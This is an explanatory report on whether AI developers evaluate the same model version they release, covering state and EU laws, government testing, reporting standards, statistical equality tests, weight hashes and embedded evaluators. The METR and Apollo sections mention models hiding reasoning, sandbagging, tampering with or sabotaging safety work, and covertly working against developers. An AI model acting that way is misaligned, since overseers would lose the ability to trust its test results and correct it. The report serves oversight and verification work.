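Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law of this kind, in 2024. In September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that observers thought SB 53 was more likely to get past the governor because it "trades prescriptive engineering mandates for standardized disclosure and accountability". An early draft of SB 53, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, would have required developers to publish their reports before deploying a model. The final text also allows them to publish on the same day.

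The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses models against its capability thresholds and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of the assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

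SB 53 therefore doesn't prescribe a particular test. In the example, the developer has to test the April version only if it promised to in its own framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework names the "deployment candidate model". If that document counts as OpenAI's framework under the law, a company in OpenAI's position would have to run its automated tests on the April version, or on a variant close to it. A developer that promised only to test "during development" could report the March results. Specific promises are easier to enforce, so developers have a reason to write vague ones.

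Developers can also change their promises. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this lets it drop a promise to test the released version, release the model two weeks later, and wait another 16 days to tell the public. It would run some legal risk, because its website would meanwhile show a framework that it no longer followed.

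That risk comes from a separate provision, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It is the closest thing in SB 53 to a rule on differences between the tested and released versions. If the developer published the 50% score as a result for the released model, knowing that it had trained the model for three more weeks after the test, a prosecutor could argue that the statement was misleading. The provision exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. OpenAI's original o1 card would probably have qualified for this exemption, since it described the tested model as "near-final". A developer that says nothing about versions has a weaker defense, especially now that the o1 dispute has made the problem well known.

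SB 53 also covers some models before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the developer's staff were already using the March checkpoint and the company had assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, the summary would be due even if the model were never released. Giving the checkpoint to an outside tester doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer can do that without publishing a report.

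### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53. The original act didn't require a transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the amended act requires one that mirrors the report in SB 53. The result for the March checkpoint is the same as in California.

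New York's requirements may change, because the state has set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the act. The office can adopt regulations as needed, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It might require reports to include the model version tested for each result, without waiting for the legislature. It is less clear whether the office could require tests of the released weights, since a regulation has to implement the act, and the duties taken from California concern disclosure.

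Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires similar reports when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. It also argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide. The developer in the example would probably write one report for all three states.

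Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the new element "independent verification". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it more narrowly as a compliance audit. The difference matters for checkpoints because a compliance auditor compares what the developer did with what its framework promised. If the framework promised tests of the released version and the developer stopped testing at the March checkpoint, the auditor should notice. If the framework allowed tests on any late checkpoint, the developer complied, and the audit would not reveal the ten-point gain.

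An annual audit could also take place many months after an April release, when the model may already have been replaced. OpenAI replaced the first o1 within two weeks. The audit probably helps with this problem mainly because the staff who choose which version to test know that somebody will later read the records.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If retesting would delay a launch by four weeks, the fine alone gives the company little reason to wait, although the damage to its reputation from a public finding against it might be worse.

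### The same release under each law

| Rules | Must the developer test the April version? | Can it use the March results? | What if the April version is more capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | It must evaluate the model; the article doesn't name a version | No specific rule | The developer must keep assessing and reducing the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, except where earlier results are "still appropriate" | Yes, with a margin for later gains | It can't proceed if the risk is no longer acceptable |
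| California, SB 53 | Only if its own framework promises this | Yes, if the report doesn't mislead | Staying silent about a known gain could be a misleading statement |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, unless new regulations add to it | As in California | The report is the main safeguard |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | An annual audit may reveal a broken promise |

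The EU's rules are the strictest for a developer that signs the Code and sells in all these places. Largely the same work can meet the American rules, so the Code may affect what American customers get. A signatory gives the AI Office the fuller comparison of versions, but it has to publish only a summary of its report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Government testing by agreement

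Developers also voluntarily give government institutes access to unreleased models. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter pointed out that the UK's institute has no regulation to enforce. It can publish its findings, but it can't require a developer to submit the final version for testing.

US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested o1 during a limited period of access and shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, so the company could have acted on them. The public summary came out on December 18, 2024, a day after OpenAI launched the improved o1. The institutes made no claims about versions other than the one they tested, so nobody was responsible for finding out whether the results applied to the model people were using.

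Voluntary tests can also make the reports required by state laws misleading. In the example, suppose that a government institute tests the March checkpoint. California requires the April report to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but not to name the version they tested. The developer could truthfully write that a government institute had tested the model before release, and many readers would assume that the institute had tested the released version.

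### Toward a rule on the final weights

Steven Adler's proposed minimum testing period and the pre-release tests that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would both go further than the state laws, but neither expressly requires testing the final weights.

The objection that repeated tests would delay urgent safety fixes is stronger against a legal rule than against a voluntary norm. A company that repeats its tests by choice can make an exception, but a statute that required every result to come from the final weights would force it to either break the law or leave the flaw in place until it had retested. If the statute exempted safety fixes, developers could be tempted to label ordinary improvements as safety fixes.

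The EU's rule for updates avoids part of this problem by requiring a new assessment only when a change materially undermines the earlier justification. A legislature could apply the same test to training between the last evaluation and the first release, but it would still have to decide who judges whether a change is material. The Code leaves the first decision to the developer. Under an American version without a body like the AI Office, nobody would review that decision until an auditor or prosecutor did.

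A disclosure rule would be easier to pass and to obey. It could require a version of aviation's conformity statement that names the model version behind each result and justifies any mismatch with the released model. Companies could comply on the day of release without repeating any studies, so the objection about delay would not apply. California's legislature could add this statement to the list of items in its transparency report. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter have recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. If the Commission follows that schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027, and the Commission could use it to replace "still appropriate" with a measurable limit.

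## How outsiders can check which version was tested

A law could require developers to name the version used for each test result, but the name is useful only if somebody can check it. Outsiders can do this in several ways, and the stronger checks generally require more help from the developer.

### Names and statements

The weakest evidence that a test result applies to the released model is the developer's own statement, such as the one OpenAI added to its o1 system card two weeks late. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which catalogs verification methods, rates self-reported test results as giving "very little confidence" on their own. A statement from an outside tester is better evidence, because the tester isn't selling the model. SecureBio, for instance, stated which versions of GPT-5.5 it had tested and when, and noted that the filter for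 biological content was off. But a tester who uses a model through an API can't see its weights.

A model's public name doesn't settle which version was tested either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the weights, system prompt, filters and settings behind a name can all change while the name stays the same. They examined the most detailed label they could find, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI supplies through its API. After 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they concluded that none of the names, including those with a fixed date, reliably led to one configuration. Some of the changes may have been routine maintenance that left the weights unchanged, but a user can't tell from the label.

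### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria covers the version tested. To meet the minimum, a developer must report which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model, which safeguards were on, and which version produced each result. To get full credit, a developer that tested only versions that differed from the released model must also estimate how much their capability differed from the released model's.

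OpenAI's original o1 card would not have met McCaslin and colleagues' minimum. The corrected card might have come close to full credit, because they accept a brief description in words as an estimate, and OpenAI's phrase "incremental post-training improvements" is such a description.

The standard also suggests running both versions on a benchmark that still leaves room for higher scores. For example, OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio later tested them on a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that compared two versions on the easier format could have honestly reported no difference.

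That example comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also helped write STREAM. The paper graded three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report. These totals cover everything from grading to comparisons with human experts, so they don't show how well each company identified the versions it tested. However, none of the reports gave full details of elicitation, which an outsider would need to repeat a test on the released model under the same conditions.

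### METR's questions to OpenAI

A developer may answer a tester's questions privately even if it wouldn't publish the answers. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR said OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities, and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning, were not misleading.

Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR kept the exact wording out of its public report. Sato also confirmed that METR had tested the version called gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would have been good to specify this.

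For the next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. METR had also relied on OpenAI's assertions for GPT-5, so it probably asked similar questions about that model.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
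| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety functions, and people had some oversight of its security-critical work |

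OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind its forecast of later models.

The answers strengthened METR's conclusions because test scores alone can't rule out a much better elicitation method, and the developer is best placed to know whether one exists. The third row also helps with the checkpoint problem, because OpenAI would have had trouble saying it knew of no contradictory evidence if it had seen a later version score far higher.

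The published assurances don't include a statement that the tested and released weights were identical, though METR could easily add that question. METR assumed the answers it received were true and did not verify them. OpenAI's staff also had to review and approve METR's reports on this model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

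### Comparing the answers

Outsiders can also compare two versions by their answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for finding out whether a company that hosts a model has altered it. They suggest that a user could also compare a service with itself at an earlier date. A tester with early access to a checkpoint could therefore save its answers and repeat the prompts after release, as follows:

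1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the checkpoint K and ten from the released model R, with the same settings.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. Call the average count A.
4. Compute the distance between the two versions:

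   D = A(K, K) + A(R, R) − 2 × A(K, R).

5. Shuffle the answers from both versions together, split them at random into two groups, and compute D again. Repeat this many times to see how large D gets by chance.
6. Reject the claim that the versions are the same if the original D is larger than all but 5% of the shuffled ones.

Suppose two answers from the same version match at 20 of 50 positions on average, while an answer from K matches an answer from R at 18 on average. Then D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

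#### How often the test is wrong

With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, Gao and colleagues' test detected a range of alterations, such as compression and hidden watermarks, with a median power (the chance of detecting a real alteration) of 77.4%. If an outsider initially thought there was a 50% chance that a company had altered its model, a test with those rates would raise that probability to about 94% if it flagged the model and lower it to about 19% if it didn't.

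The test can detect small amounts of training. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model, they detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps. Training on computer code also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Weeks of late training should therefore be easy to detect.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published.

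Honest services can also differ from one another, for example in how randomly they choose each word or in their default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted two tests and set their alarm thresholds high enough to allow for such differences. One was Gao's test, and the other was a newer test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which had reported higher statistical power than Gao's method. With 200 requests, neither adapted test ever detected a service that answered 10% of them with a different model.

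TokenRhythm's own method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When a tenth of a service's answers came from a substitute model, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model served from the developer's own platform, it never did. This shows that a closely related model can go undetected, although replacing a whole model should be easier to detect than replacing a tenth of its answers. The method also requires the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

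#### A difference is not a danger

A rejection means only that the two versions answer differently. Training that makes a model friendlier can change the wording of all its answers without making it better at hacking. Late training could also make a model better at hacking while barely changing how it continues a Wikipedia article.

Gao and colleagues checked how well D tracked performance on a set of programming tasks. They found a moderate relationship, with D accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392). Sometimes D was large because two models had failed in different ways.

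Passing the test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass covers only the sampled answers and doesn't certify that a service provides the model it claims to. Ristea and Mavroudis write that a company that knew the likely prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.

For a near-final checkpoint, the developer has usually said that it kept training, so outsiders don't need a test to know that the released model is different. Equality testing is more useful when a developer claims that nothing changed. If the test shows a difference, outsiders have a reason to ask for a bridging test on dangerous tasks.

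### Fingerprints of the weights

If the tested weights and the released weights have the same cryptographic hash, they are the same weights. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure such as SHA-256 computes from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it.

The digests stop matching if even one weight changes, because the hash function is designed so that any change to the weights produces an unrelated digest. An outsider who finds a mismatch therefore can't tell whether the developer rounded one number or ran three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

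Even compressing a model changes its hash, so the compressed version no longer matches the original. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a workaround in which protected hardware compresses the model, hashes both versions, and signs a statement linking the two hashes. This proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that it scores the same.

Anyone can hash the weights of an open model. With a closed model, outsiders would have to trust the company's report of the hash or use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a record of what it ran. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected hardware hashes the weights once at startup, and a verifier compares the result with the expected hash. The signed record also covers the system prompt. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements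 About AI Development* estimated that this kind of check was one to four years away, and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

A developer could publish the digest of the tested weights in its system card now, without waiting for the hardware, at almost no cost. Outsiders couldn't immediately check the digest of a closed model, but an auditor with access to the developer's servers could check it later, and the developer could no longer change its account of which version it had tested.

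### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside a company could compare the digests, read the training records, and run dangerous capability tests on both versions. This is the strongest of these checks because it can show both that two versions differ and whether the difference matters.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI backed their "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' sources said that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described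 all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

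On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic had therefore largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, but its other partners had less access, and SecureBio still needed approval to publish.

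OpenAI had gone less far by late November. On November 16, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord that it and other companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

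Apollo's team of six has four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. The team's access to selected training checkpoints and unreleased models might let it compare a tested version with a released one, but that is not the purpose of the announced work. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.
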